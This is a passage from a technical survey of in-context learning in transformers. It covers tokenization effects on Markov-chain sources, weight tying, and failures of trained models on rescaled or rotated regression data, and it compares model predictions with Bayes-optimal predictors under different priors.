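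Much of the theory still uses the joint layout, with one token per pair. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) uses it with masked linear attention, whereas *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports experiments that feed K pairs to a two-layer transformer as 2K alternating tokens. If such a transformer uses its first layer to combine the two tokens of each pair, it has only one layer left for regression.

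Joint tokens are also possible for Markov data. In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) put a whole short chain into each token and treat its last symbol as the output. All chains in a prompt share one transition table, which changes from prompt to prompt. As in the regression layout, joint tokens remove the need for copying, but the symbols in a chain depend on one another, and the best weights for one layer of linear attention are more complicated. Ding and colleagues found these weights exactly for chains of two symbols. For longer chains they could solve only an enlarged version of the problem, and they proved that translating its solution back into attention weights is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

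### Breaking symbols into smaller pieces

Most work on Markov chains uses one token per symbol. Fesharaki and colleagues ask what happens if each symbol becomes a block of M smaller pieces, as when a model reads bytes instead of words. Their source has order k, so the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the last k symbols. They compare a predictor given the last w symbols with one given the last Mw pieces, which nominally cover the same stretch of data.

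They prove that the lowest achievable loss, in bits per original symbol, rises by exactly

Σ_{θ=2}^{M} I(X_θ; D_θ | W_θ) + M · I(Θ; X_Θ | W_Θ).

X_θ is the piece at position θ within the current symbol, and W_θ is the window of Mw pieces before it. D_θ contains those pieces of the last w complete symbols that have dropped out of the window, and Θ is a position within the symbol, chosen uniformly at random. I(A; B | C) is the number of bits of information A gives about B when C is already known.

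The sum over θ measures how much missing context worsens prediction. Suppose M = 2 and w = 1. When the predictor reaches the second bit of a symbol, its two-bit window contains the first bit of that symbol and only the second bit of the previous one. This effect disappears when w is greater than k, because the window then still includes all the relevant context.

The other term is the loss added by not knowing the position within a symbol, and it can remain even when no context is missing. For example, suppose a memoryless source emits a or b with probability 1/2 each, coded as 00 and 01. Its entropy, the lowest possible average loss, is 1 bit per symbol. The first bit of each code is always 0, so all the uncertainty is in the second. There are three cases for a predictor given only the last two bits.

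| Last two bits | Frequency | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.81 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

A 1 can only be the end of a b, so after 01 a new symbol begins, and its first bit is 0. After 10 the new symbol has already begun, and its second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But 00 may be a complete a, or the end of one a and the beginning of the next symbol. These cases are equally likely, so the predictor has to assign a probability of 1/4 to the next bit being 1. The average loss is 0.656 per bit, or about 1.31 per symbol, although the recoding has lost no information.

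A longer window reduces the problem, because a single 1 anywhere in it shows where the symbols begin. For a window of 2w bits, the loss in this example is about 1 + 0.62/2^w, which is 1.16 for four bits and 1.02 for ten. With an unlimited window, the gap disappears for every source.

### Whether position information closes the gap

The predictors in the theorem have access only to the contents of the window, but a transformer usually also receives positions. In the example, a model given only the window and whether the next bit's position is odd or even could bring the loss down to 1 by always predicting 0 for the first bit and giving 0 and 1 equal probability for the second.

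Whether a transformer has this information depends on where its windows start. If every window begins at a symbol boundary, the position in the window reveals the position within the symbol, and the second term of the theorem disappears. The term remains if windows can begin anywhere. In particular, when every prediction uses a full window of Mw pieces, the next piece always comes directly after the last position, so its position doesn't reveal which part of a symbol it is.

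Fesharaki and colleagues tested the effect with four-layer transformers that had sinusoidal positional encodings, which represent each position as a set of wave values. The source had order 2, and each symbol consisted of three pieces. One model had a window of three symbols and the other a window of nine pieces, so neither lacked relevant context. After 40,000 training steps, the model working with pieces had still settled at a higher loss, averaged over three runs, so positional encodings alone did not close the gap. It is unclear from the published description whether training windows began at symbol boundaries, so the result may not hold for aligned windows.

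Predictors that count how often each piece follows each context, without any position information, gave a cleaner check of the theorem. Their extra loss closely matched the formula on several randomly chosen sources. The source stayed fixed throughout each run, for both these predictors and the transformers, so the experiments concern in-weights learning. They do not measure how smaller pieces affect a model that must also estimate a new table from each sequence.

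### Joining symbols into larger tokens

Language-model tokenizers usually do the opposite and join frequent strings into single tokens. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a common method, starts with single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens. For their theory, Fesharaki and colleagues use a greedy tokenizer, which reads from left to right and always takes the longest matching string in its vocabulary. With the vocabulary 0, 1, 01 and 010, it cuts 0101110100 into 010, 1, 1, 1, 010 and 0, so six tokens cover ten symbols.

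If every window of w tokens covers at least s symbols, the best predictor using w tokens has a loss per original symbol no higher than that of the best predictor using s symbols. A window of fewer than k tokens can therefore be enough for a source of order k.

With greedy tokenization, the end of a token carries information about the next symbol, and the proof has to account for this. In the example, the token 01 can never come directly before the symbol 0, because the tokenizer would have produced 010 instead. To turn a symbol predictor into a token predictor, Fesharaki and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the symbols in a token by the probability that the token ends there, then divide by the probability that the previous token ended where it did. Over a whole sequence, nearly all these extra factors cancel, and their remaining effect does not grow with the length of the sequence.

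The condition on every window is strict, because a vocabulary normally includes single symbols and some windows may contain nothing else. In the example, a long run of 1s produces one token per symbol. A more practical version of the result allows a small probability ε that a window covers fewer than s symbols. The loss then increases by at most

ε log₂ V / ℓ,

where V is the size of the vocabulary and ℓ is the average number of symbols per token. A tokenizer with long tokens on average can still do badly under this bound if its windows are often unusually short.

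To test this effect, Fesharaki and colleagues trained transformers with about 790,000 parameters on 25 million bits from a binary source of order 12. They used both the raw bits and BPE tokens, with vocabularies of up to 20 tokens. On raw bits, the model needed a window of 12 to reach the entropy of the source. With a window of only four BPE tokens, the final loss fell toward that entropy as the vocabulary grew. Tokenized models also reached a comparable loss in fewer training steps. The theory does not explain this faster training, because it concerns the best possible predictor with a given window and does not guarantee that a transformer can represent or learn that predictor.

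### Predicting from frequencies

Tokenization can also help when the context window is long enough. Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran (2024), in *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*, trained transformers on one fixed binary source of order 2. Each bit depends only on the bit two places earlier and differs from it with probability 0.8. Zeros and ones are equally common, so a model that predicts only from symbol frequencies has a loss of 1 bit per symbol, compared with a best possible loss of 0.72 bits.

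Without tokenization, the models did no better than predicting symbols from their overall frequencies, even when the researchers varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the embedding size. With a BPE vocabulary of ten tokens, models with up to 70 times fewer parameters came close to the best possible loss.

The tokenized models learned little about how one token depends on another. In a test with a vocabulary of 20 tokens, a model gave nearly the same next-token probabilities at almost every point in the sequence. It still predicted from frequencies, but these were now the frequencies of strings, which contained most of the dependence between bits.

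A simple calculation shows why this works. Cut a first-order chain into blocks of r symbols, and let a model predict each block from its overall frequency. The model misses the link between the end of one block and the start of the next, but it captures every link within a block. If H is the entropy of the source and H₁ is the loss from symbol frequencies alone, the loss per symbol is

(1 − 1/r) H + (1/r) H₁.

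For a first-order source that switches with probability 0.8, H is 0.72 and H₁ is 1. The loss is then 1 when tokens are single symbols, 0.86 when they are blocks of two, and 0.75 when they are blocks of ten.

Fixed blocks of r bits need a vocabulary of 2^r tokens, which soon becomes impractical. If a binary source switches with probability 0.001, the blocks must be about 87 bits long to bring the loss within a factor of two of the optimum, and this requires 2^87 tokens. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a vocabulary learned from the data can achieve the same loss with about a million tokens, because its tokens can represent the long runs that occur in the data. Their proof uses a vocabulary from the Lempel–Ziv–Welch compression algorithm. They obtained a weaker guarantee for a modified form of BPE.

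### Higher-order chains without tokenization

The model fails on raw symbols even though it has enough capacity to succeed. For a fixed source in which each bit depends on the bit two places earlier, one attention head that always selects the previous position supplies all the necessary information. Training must have failed to find this solution.

Makkuva and colleagues had seen the same failure on a fixed source of this kind with switching probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. Adding layers did not help, but restricting attention to recent symbols did. A single-layer model learned the source with windows of up to about 50 symbols, but with a window of 100 it again predicted from symbol frequencies. Deeper models needed even shorter windows.

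Later work limits how far this result generalizes. In *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024), two-layer transformers with one head per layer learned chains of order up to 4 from raw symbols when trained long enough. Three-layer transformers learned chains of order 8, the highest order tested. Edelman and colleagues had reported that single-head models could not get beyond first-order statistics, so training length matters.

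But these experiments also tested in-context learning, and they drew transition tables at random from a Dirichlet distribution (a later section discusses such priors) instead of using a fixed source. Random tables may be easier to learn step by step. In a typical random table of order 2, the most recent symbol alone improves the prediction a little, so a model can start there and refine its prediction. In the fixed sources of the earlier experiments, the most recent bit is useless on its own because neighbouring bits are independent. Longer training might overcome this obstacle too, but the experiments with random tables do not test that.

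The order-12 experiment by Fesharaki and colleagues fits this account. Their source was fixed, but its table was random and the window was short. The transformer learned the source from raw bits. The table compares the four sets of experiments.

| Study | Source in each training run | Result on raw symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Makkuva and colleagues | One fixed chain of order 2 | Symbol frequencies only, unless the attention window is short |
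| Rajaraman and colleagues, on tokenization | One fixed chain of order 2 | Symbol frequencies only |
| Fesharaki and colleagues | One fixed random chain of order 12 | Learned with a window of 12 |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, on depth | Random tables, estimated in context | Learned up to order 4 with two layers and order 8 with three |

Theorists have also asked how large a transformer must be for the in-context version. The model needs an induction head that matches the last k symbols in order, not only the current one. One construction uses k heads in the first layer, each retrieving one of the preceding symbols. *Transformers on Markov Data* gives another with a single head per layer and about log₂(k + 1) attention layers, since each layer can double the stretch of text summarized in a token.

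With layer normalization, a three-layer construction works for any order. The first layers combine the last k symbols into one vector, weighting each place by a different power of two, so every history produces a different vector. The last layer finds matching histories by taking inner products of these vectors, which can fail without normalization. Suppose k = 2, the older symbol has weight 1 and the newer one has weight 2. The history A B then gives the vector (1, 2), and B B gives (0, 3). The inner product of (1, 2) with itself is 5, but with (0, 3) it is 6, so attention would give the wrong history more weight. Once both vectors are scaled to length 1, the correct match scores 1 and the wrong one 0.89.

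This may explain why the trained models did better than theory without normalization would suggest. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a two-layer attention-only model with one head cannot form an induction head for order 4 if its first layer's attention pattern depends only on position. Their trained two-layer model, which included normalization and feed-forward layers, learned order 4. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces the requirement further, proving that two layers are enough for any order, with two heads in the first layer and one in the second.

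A single layer is more limited, although the known bound matters only for long sequences. For sequences of length T with three possible symbols, a one-layer transformer that accurately estimates third-order statistics must satisfy

2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3,

where H is the number of heads, d the embedding dimension and p the number of bits per stored value. With 16-bit values and 1,000 symbols, 2H + d must be at least about 21, which almost any model satisfies. With 100,000 symbols it must be at least about 2,080. These size limits apply to models that estimate a new table in context. They do not explain the failures on a fixed source, for which one layer is enough.

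### One embedding for input and output

Even a first-order chain can cause problems with weight tying, where the model uses the same vectors to encode symbols and to predict them. Weight tying is common in language models because it saves parameters. Makkuva and colleagues studied it in a single-layer transformer trained on one fixed binary chain, where p is the probability of switching from 0 to 1 and q is the probability of switching from 1 to 0.

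They proved that a bad local minimum exists whenever p + q is greater than 1. At this point the model ignores its input and always predicts a 1 with probability p/(p + q), the overall frequency of 1s. Small changes to the weights cannot lower the loss, although a better solution exists elsewhere. In their experiment with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, training ended at such a point. The model predicted a 1 with probability 0.38 at every position, whereas the correct probabilities are 0.5 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1. Its loss was about 0.96 bits per symbol, compared with 0.89 for the correct probabilities.

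The sign of the dependence explains the threshold. When p + q exceeds 1, a 1 is less likely after a 1 than after a 0, so the current symbol should lower the predicted probability of its own repetition. With tied weights, the direct path through the network multiplies the embedding vector by itself, which always gives a positive number and favours repetition. Slightly increasing an embedding that is near zero therefore makes the predictions worse. The feed-forward layer can reverse the sign only if its weights are large enough.

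Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, examined this in a simplified model with two trainable numbers, e for the embedding and w for the feed-forward weights. The current symbol changes the log-odds of a 1 by

e² (1 + 2w|w|),

and the correct value is log[(1 − p)(1 − q)/(pq)]. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.8 this is −1.39, so w must be below about −0.71. Training usually starts from weights near zero, where the factor in brackets is positive, and gradient descent then shrinks e to zero. The analysis also shows that bad local minima exist when p + q is less than 1, but they lie where w is below −0.71, so training from small weights normally avoids them. The initial weights therefore matter as well as the source.

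When the weights are untied, the input and output vectors can point in opposite directions, and the bad minimum becomes a saddle point, from which some small changes lower the loss. Makkuva and colleagues found that untied single-layer models learned the correct probabilities for p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. Models with two or more layers learned them even with tied weights, after a plateau at the loss from predicting symbol frequencies alone. But weight tying does not explain the other failures in this section. The order-2 sources remained difficult with untied weights, and Fesharaki and colleagues did not tie the weights in the models that did worse on smaller pieces.

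A lossless recoding can move some sources across the threshold. If a first-order chain switches with probability 0.8 from either symbol, then p + q = 1.6. Flipping every second bit turns switches into repetitions and vice versa, so the recoded chain switches with probability 0.2 and p + q = 0.4. By this analysis, a single-layer model with tied weights and a small initialization should get stuck on the original sequence but learn the recoded one.

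## Experiments that rescale or rotate regression data

Rescaling or rotating the test data given to a trained model shows how far its learned procedure generalizes beyond its training data. With least squares, multiplying all the outputs by ten multiplies the prediction by ten, and rotating all the inputs together leaves the prediction unchanged. A transformer can match least squares on its training distribution and still lack both properties.

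In an early test, Garg and colleagues changed the length of the query vector given to their trained transformer while keeping the examples the same. The error barely rose when the query was between a sixteenth and twice its original length, and it grew slowly outside that range. They also altered whole prompts by skewing the covariance of the inputs, rescaling the data or adding noise to the outputs, and they drew the examples from one orthant (a region where every coordinate keeps its sign) and the query from another. Accuracy held up well enough overall that they credited the model with a fairly general form of linear regression.

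Most of these changes were mild in that Garg and colleagues kept the inputs' average squared length at 20, except when testing scale itself. Training had also covered all 20 directions, so a skewed prompt was unusual only in how strongly it used each one. Later experiments moved further from the training data.

### Polynomials with larger coefficients

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless polynomials of one variable, with a separate model for each degree from 1 to 6. They drew inputs and coefficients uniformly from [−1, 1] and used up to 41 points per sequence. At test time, they drew the coefficients from [−σ, σ] and kept the input distribution the same. They scored only predictions made after enough examples to determine the polynomial, so least squares is exact at every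 σ.

For straight lines, the transformer's squared error was 9 × 10⁻⁶ at σ = 1, 0.04 at σ = 2, 0.62 at σ = 3 and 27 at σ = 10. Some increase is unavoidable, because even if a predictor scales its answers with the data, its squared error grows as σ². That growth would give an error of 9 × 10⁻⁴ at σ = 10, but the transformer's error was 30,000 times that.

Kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on fixed nonlinear features of the inputs, behaves as expected. With a polynomial kernel, its error rose about a hundredfold, from 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.3 × 10⁻³.

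Naim and colleagues call the transformer's failure a cliff, but the term fits only the early rise in error, which is more gradual at larger σ. As a share of the average squared output, the error is 2% at σ = 2, 15% at σ = 3 and 65% at σ = 10. Most test lines are also soon outside the training range, with both coefficients within [−1, 1] in only one case in nine at σ = 3 and one in a hundred at σ = 10. The curves for the other degrees look similar, with unnormalized errors between 29 and 38 at σ = 10.

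A model trained on lines with inputs between 0 and 1 failed sharply on inputs between −1 and 0, which are no larger in magnitude, so a change in size is not the only cause of failure. If positive and negative slopes are equally common, replacing x with −x turns those test data back into data like the training data. The sign change is therefore another lossless recoding that makes a trained model fail.

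The same pattern appeared when the rules were small random neural networks with ten inputs. Multiplying the outputs by ten raised the relative error from 23% to 79%, and tripling the input range raised it to 77%. This evidence is weaker because the model was already far from accurate before either change.

### How layer normalization bounds the predictions

Part of the explanation is a hard limit on what these models can output. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's d entries and divides by their standard deviation. The squares of the resulting entries sum to at most d, so the vector's length is at most √d, or 16 for the width of 256 used here. A learned scale γ and shift β then stretch and move the vector, and its length becomes at most

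16 · max|γ| + ‖β‖.

In a standard transformer, this normalization comes just before the readout, which takes an inner product with a fixed vector. Predictions therefore stay within a fixed range, whatever the prompt. A straight line with a non-zero slope is unbounded, so the model must be wrong on some inputs.

Normalization elsewhere in the network has no such effect. Each layer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream, and a large input can pass along it without shrinking.

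The proof establishes that a limit exists but not where it lies, so experiments have to locate it. With large enough readout weights, the limit could be a million, which would not affect tests at σ = 10. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained a model with inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5. Its predictions followed the line 9x until they reached about 30 and −30, then levelled off. The largest output possible in training was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30, so the researchers conjectured that models memorize the extreme values in their training data.

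That conjecture does not fit all the later results. One model in the polynomial study, a variant with nonlinear input and output maps, was trained on lines whose outputs lay between −2 and 2. As the query grew very large, the model's predictions settled at −0.39 on one side and 0.15 on the other, well inside the training range.

Removing the limit did not reveal a working regression method, so the limit was not the whole problem. Naim and colleagues first deleted the final normalization from a trained model, which raised the error to 434 even at σ = 1. That result means little, because the readout had adapted to normalized vectors. They then trained a new model without the final normalization. It was slightly more accurate than the original at σ = 1, but its error was 0.63 at σ = 3 and 36 at σ = 10. Training with a larger γ, which widens the permitted range, didn't help either.

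### Scaling and normalizing the labels

A more direct test multiplies all the outputs in a prompt by a constant α and divides the new prediction by α times the old one. For noiseless regression, this recoding loses no information, and least squares gives a ratio of 1 for every α. The transformer's ratio fell well below 1 as α grew, with or without the final normalization, so its predictions grew more slowly than the data.

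The linear-attention models in the proofs handle rescaled outputs correctly because their predictions are proportional to the outputs in the examples. They can fail when the covariance of the inputs changes. A full transformer can fail under either change, since its feed-forward layers and internal normalization respond nonlinearly to the outputs as well as to the inputs.

Naim and colleagues tried dividing each prompt's outputs by their typical size and multiplying the prediction by the same factor afterwards. This improved accuracy far from the training range, but it raised the error at σ = 1 from 9 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.10, almost a quarter of the average squared output.

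They count this as a further sign that the failure persists, but the correction changes the kind of failure. A predictor with this correction scales its answers with the data by construction, so its error should grow only as σ², to about 10 at σ = 10, compared with 27 for the original. It is still a poor regression method, but its relative error is then the same at every scale.

### Whether attention causes the failure

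Naim and colleagues also propose that attention narrows under distribution shift, leaving the model with too few examples to work from. If the highest attention score exceeds all others by Δ, the softmax gives that token a weight of at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)),

where n is the number of tokens. With 81 tokens and a gap of 5, a single token receives at least 65% of the attention. To measure the narrowing they used the effective context size, 1/Σ_j a_j², which equals n for even attention and 1 when everything goes to one token. In the first layer it shrank to about 1.8 on average when queries came from a range nine times as wide as in training.

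The evidence that this causes the failure is weak. In that measurement only the queries were out of range, whereas the large errors above came from larger coefficients with ordinary inputs. Flattening the attention of a trained model did not reduce the errors. Models trained from the start with flatter softmax, linear attention or several other replacements had errors between 28 and 38 at σ = 10.

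Another of their experiments suggests that attention does not cause the failure. They built a set regressor, which passes each example through a small feed-forward network, averages the results and feeds the average to a second network along with the query. It has no attention or normalization, and it failed at least as badly as the transformer. They also built a hybrid in which a transformer receives only the inputs and turns them into features, and a built-in ridge regression fits those features to the outputs. The table gives squared errors for straight lines.

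| Predictor | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27 |
| Trained without final normalization | 0.000004 | 0.63 | 36 |
| Trained with linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 30 |
| Set regressor | 0.00007 | 2.3 | 42 |
| Transformer features with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Polynomial kernel ridge regression | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |

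The two methods that still work after rescaling have a form that makes their predictions proportional to the outputs. The others had to learn that property from data at a single scale. Their shared failure is therefore more likely to come from the training distribution than from any component specific to transformers, although final normalization would still eventually impose a limit.

### Layer normalization as a means of division

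Layer normalization can also help a network do regression. For a straight line with an intercept, the least-squares prediction at the query u is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the example inputs and outputs, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the outputs. Linear attention supplies sums and products but cannot divide by V. Gradient descent gets round this by taking many small steps. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, instead uses the division that layer normalization already performs.

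The network has two layers, two heads per layer and vectors with four entries. Its first layer subtracts the averages. Its second layer produces, before normalization, the vector

(V, s, −s, −V), with s = C(u − x̄)/(√2 K),

where K is a large constant. Because s is tiny, the standard deviation of the four entries is almost exactly V/√2. Dividing s by it gives (C/V)(u − x̄)/K, and the output weights multiply by K.

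Suppose V = 4, C = 2, u − x̄ = 3 and K = 1,000. Then s is 0.0042 and the standard deviation is 2.83. Dividing s by the standard deviation gives 0.0015, and multiplying that by 1,000 gives 1.5, which equals (2/4) × 3.

The trick depends on s staying small. As s grows, it begins to dominate the standard deviation, and the quotient approaches √2 but never exceeds it. The operation that performs the division therefore also limits the slope term, though the limit in this example is a generous 1,414.

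To test whether training finds this solution, Hagiwara trained ten such networks with least-squares predictions as targets and a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. If a network divides in this way, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second layer should correlate strongly with 1/V across prompts. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in two of the ten runs but was only 0.51 in the most accurate run, so that network probably used another method.

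A later version, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, masks the query so that it no longer affects the averages. Two of the ten runs again had a correlation above 0.9. One of these was also the most accurate run, and closer analysis showed that its output matched the least-squares formula, with coefficients within 0.3% of the correct values. But four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size would have been about as accurate, so accuracy alone could not have identified the method. In total, 4 of 20 networks showed the expected indication of division, under training conditions that favoured it.

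### Directions absent from training

The polynomial experiments concern scale, while Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) studied direction in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They used the 20-dimensional task and a GPT-2-style model like that of Garg and colleagues. They trained the model only on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace, then tested it on inputs from that subspace, from the perpendicular 10-dimensional subspace, and from the whole space. They compared the model with least squares, ridge regression, Bayesian regression, kernel ridge regression and gradient descent.

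The transformer did well on inputs within the training subspace but failed badly on inputs perpendicular to it, where least squares was as accurate as before. When the two kinds of input were blended, the transformer's error rose gradually with the perpendicular share. The transformer also did not match least squares on inputs projected onto the training subspace, which is how a model would behave if it had learned least squares within that subspace and ignored everything else.

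The network passes inputs and outputs through the same learned linear map, with each output written as a vector that has its value in the first coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The training loss therefore depends on the map only along the ten input directions and the first coordinate axis, which gives reason to expect trouble when test inputs use the remaining nine directions. Garg and colleagues' skewed inputs did not test their model along untrained directions, which may be why it still performed well on them. Hill and colleagues instead attribute the earlier success to the shift occurring between the examples and the query. That explanation applies to the orthant test but not to the tests that changed whole prompts.

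Hill and colleagues also argue that the transformer falls short of least squares on its own training distribution, because its error was several orders of magnitude higher even with more than enough examples. This argument is weak. Least squares is exact up to rounding when the data has no noise, and the error of their ridge regression was higher by a similar margin. The gap rules out an exact implementation of least squares, but not a good approximation.

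Hill and colleagues also give a way to recognize unfamiliar prompts from the network's internal vectors. For each prompt, they collected the vectors just before the readout, one for each input, and found the directions in which these vectors were largest. With familiar prompts, two directions dominated and were nearly the same every time. They call this stable pair a spectral signature. With perpendicular inputs, the vectors were spread more evenly across directions, and the main directions varied from prompt to prompt.

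A statistical test fitted to the signature accepted 94% of new prompts from the training subspace and 19% of those from the perpendicular subspace. The test accepted more than 90% of both for a model trained on the whole space, as expected. The signature also matters for the output. The two leading directions accounted for about 90% of the squared length of the readout vector on prompts from the training subspace, compared with 35% on perpendicular ones.

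Prompts with a weaker signature had higher errors, but this correlation was computed across familiar and unfamiliar prompts together, so it may mostly reflect the difference between the two groups. The signature is useful as a warning but does not identify the algorithm the network runs.

### Whether the model should have learned least squares

Defenders of these models reasonably reply that training favors the best predictor for the training data, which is often not least squares. In a second version of their experiment, which supports this reply, Hill and colleagues left the inputs unrestricted and confined the weight vectors w to a ten-dimensional subspace. A predictor restricted to that subspace needs only ten examples to recover w exactly. After 15 examples, ordinary least squares still has a quarter of the baseline error because the examples determine w in only 15 of 20 directions.

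When w always comes from one subspace in training, a predictor that ignores the part of the input perpendicular to that subspace does better than least squares. This predictor must fail when w comes from the perpendicular subspace, where only the ignored part matters. The transformer did fail there, which is evidence that it learned its training task well. A test with noise supports the same conclusion. A model trained on noisy outputs performed like ridge regression, the best method for such data, even on clean prompts where least squares would have been better.

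Knowing the scale can help just as much when examples are scarce. Suppose a line a + bx has both coefficients drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], and the only example has x = 0.5. If its output is 1, then a can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and the best prediction at x = −1 is 0.25. If its output is 1.5, both coefficients must equal 1, and the best prediction is 0. The best prediction falls when the output rises, so an ideal predictor would fail the label-scaling test. An output of 3 could never occur in training, so the training distribution doesn't determine a best prediction for it.

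The reply is less convincing for the large errors in the polynomial tests. Two noiseless examples determine a line, after which knowing the range of the coefficients adds nothing. From the third point on, least squares would have been at least as good in training as whatever the transformer learned, and it would also have worked at σ = 10. Training therefore did not penalize least squares here, but it did not favor it over a method that works only within the range either. Whether or not training penalizes least squares, matching it on the training distribution is weak evidence that the transformer has learned it.

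### Training on a wider range of scales

If the problem comes from the training distribution, a broader one should help. Naim and colleagues trained more models on lines with inputs and coefficients drawn from wider ranges, and tested all of them on inputs between −1 and 1.

| Training range | Average squared output in training | Error at σ = 1 | Error at σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.000009 | 27 |
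| −5 to 5 | 78 | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| −10 to 10 | 1,144 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| −100 to 100 | 11 million | 2,218 | 2,093 |

Training on a wider range moves the failure to larger σ but does not eliminate it. The model trained on −5 to 5 had an error of 0.03 at σ = 5 and 1.6 at σ = 10. The outputs at σ = 10 never exceed 20, well below the maximum of 30 possible in training, so the failure here must come from unfamiliar coefficients rather than a ceiling on the output.

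Training on a wider range also makes a model less precise. The earlier study by Naim and colleagues found the same trade-off with Gaussian data and called it a dilemma, since a model could be accurate or general but not both. The second column of the table suggests a less fundamental explanation. For the three wider ranges, the error at σ = 1 is between 0.01% and 0.02% of the average squared output in training. Even the model trained on −100 to 100, which looks very inaccurate, is about as precise as the others by the standard it was trained to meet. Squared error measures absolute mistakes, so when a training set is full of huge outputs, errors on small ones barely affect the loss. Dividing each sequence's error by the size of its outputs would weight all scales equally.

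That would change the incentive but not the difficulty of the task. In the simplified models of Gatmiry and colleagues, a wider range of scales required more layers.

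## Experiments that change the family of rules to be learned

Training favors the best predictor for the training data, and Bayesian statistics specifies that predictor exactly. The examples in the prompt exclude some rules that the prior allows and make others more or less likely, which produces the posterior distribution. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the remaining rules' answers, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For Markov chains, the best prediction averages the rules' next-symbol probabilities in the same way.

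This Bayes-optimal predictor depends on the function class, the prior and the noise, but not on the network. According to *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), a sufficiently powerful model learns it when training reaches the optimum and errors from limited training data are negligible. If a trained transformer matches the Bayes-optimal predictions, its training has succeeded, but almost any sufficiently flexible network would have learned to make the same predictions. Departures from those predictions, the order in which a model learns its tasks, and the mechanism it uses are better evidence about transformers.

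### One linear rule under two priors

Suppose the weights w of a linear rule have a Gaussian prior with variance τ² in every direction, and the outputs contain noise of variance σ². The Bayes-optimal predictor is then ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ² times the squared length of w. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that more noise strengthens the penalty and pulls the estimate toward zero, while a wider prior weakens the penalty. Without noise, the predictor becomes least squares.

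A sparse prior leads to a different predictor than a Gaussian prior. Take two weights and a single noiseless example, with input (2, 1) and output 2. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the best estimate is the shortest fitting vector, (0.8, 0.4). Now suppose that only one weight is non-zero, with equal chances for each, and that its value is standard Gaussian. Only (1, 0) and (0, 2) fit the example, and Bayes' rule gives them probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. Their weighted average is (0.69, 0.62). For the query (0, 1), the Gaussian prior leads to a prediction of 0.4 and the sparse prior to 0.62.

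Learning the rule takes fewer examples when the weights are sparse than when they have a Gaussian prior, and the difference grows with dimension. With twenty weights, two noiseless examples identify the rule if only one weight is non-zero, whereas the Gaussian prior requires twenty.

### Linear families

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, tested how closely transformers follow such predictors by training a separate model for each of several priors on w. They used the 12-layer architecture of Garg and colleagues and mostly 20 coordinates. They compared errors and also recovered the weights implied by a model's predictions. To recover the weights, they collected the model's predictions for 40 new inputs after the same examples and solved for w.

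For two Gaussian priors, one isotropic and one with variances falling off as 1/i², the Bayes answer could be computed exactly. The trained models' errors and implied weights closely matched those of the Bayes answer at every number of examples.

The evidence is weaker for two other priors, because Panwar and colleagues compared the transformers with standard methods that are not Bayes-optimal. For sparse weights, where three of the 20 were non-zero, they used the Lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. For sign vectors, where every weight was 1 or −1, they used a method that minimizes the largest absolute weight. The transformers' errors closely tracked those of the standard method in both cases.

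| Prior on the 20 weights | Noiseless examples that determine w | Method the transformer resembled | Examples that method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 20 | Least squares | 20 |
| Three non-zero weights | 4 | Lasso | About 15 |
| Every weight 1 or −1 | 1 | Smallest maximum weight | About 10 |

The second column follows from counting the possibilities. There are 1,140 ways to place three non-zero weights among 20. All of them can fit three examples, but almost surely only the correct one can also fit a fourth. The roughly one million sign vectors almost surely give different outputs for the same input, so one exact output identifies the correct vector. The trained models' implied weights showed the sparse or sign structure only beyond about ten examples.

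Panwar and colleagues read these results as support for the Bayesian account, though they leave open whether the Lasso is close to the exact answer. The counts above imply that it is not, at least between four and ten examples. They also found that the transformer agreed with a numerical sampler on smaller problems, but it sometimes did slightly better, so the sampler was not exact either. For these two priors, the models seem to have learned a good method that is feasible to compute instead of the optimal one. Finding a sign vector from a single output requires searching through a million candidates, and a 12-layer network has no obvious way to do that.

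### Fixed nonlinear features

The rule can also be nonlinear in the input but linear in a fixed set of features. Panwar and colleagues used rules of the form w·Φ(x), where Φ(x) contains features such as sines and cosines, wavelets or products of two coordinates. With Gaussian weights and no noise, the Bayes-optimal predictor is least squares on these features.

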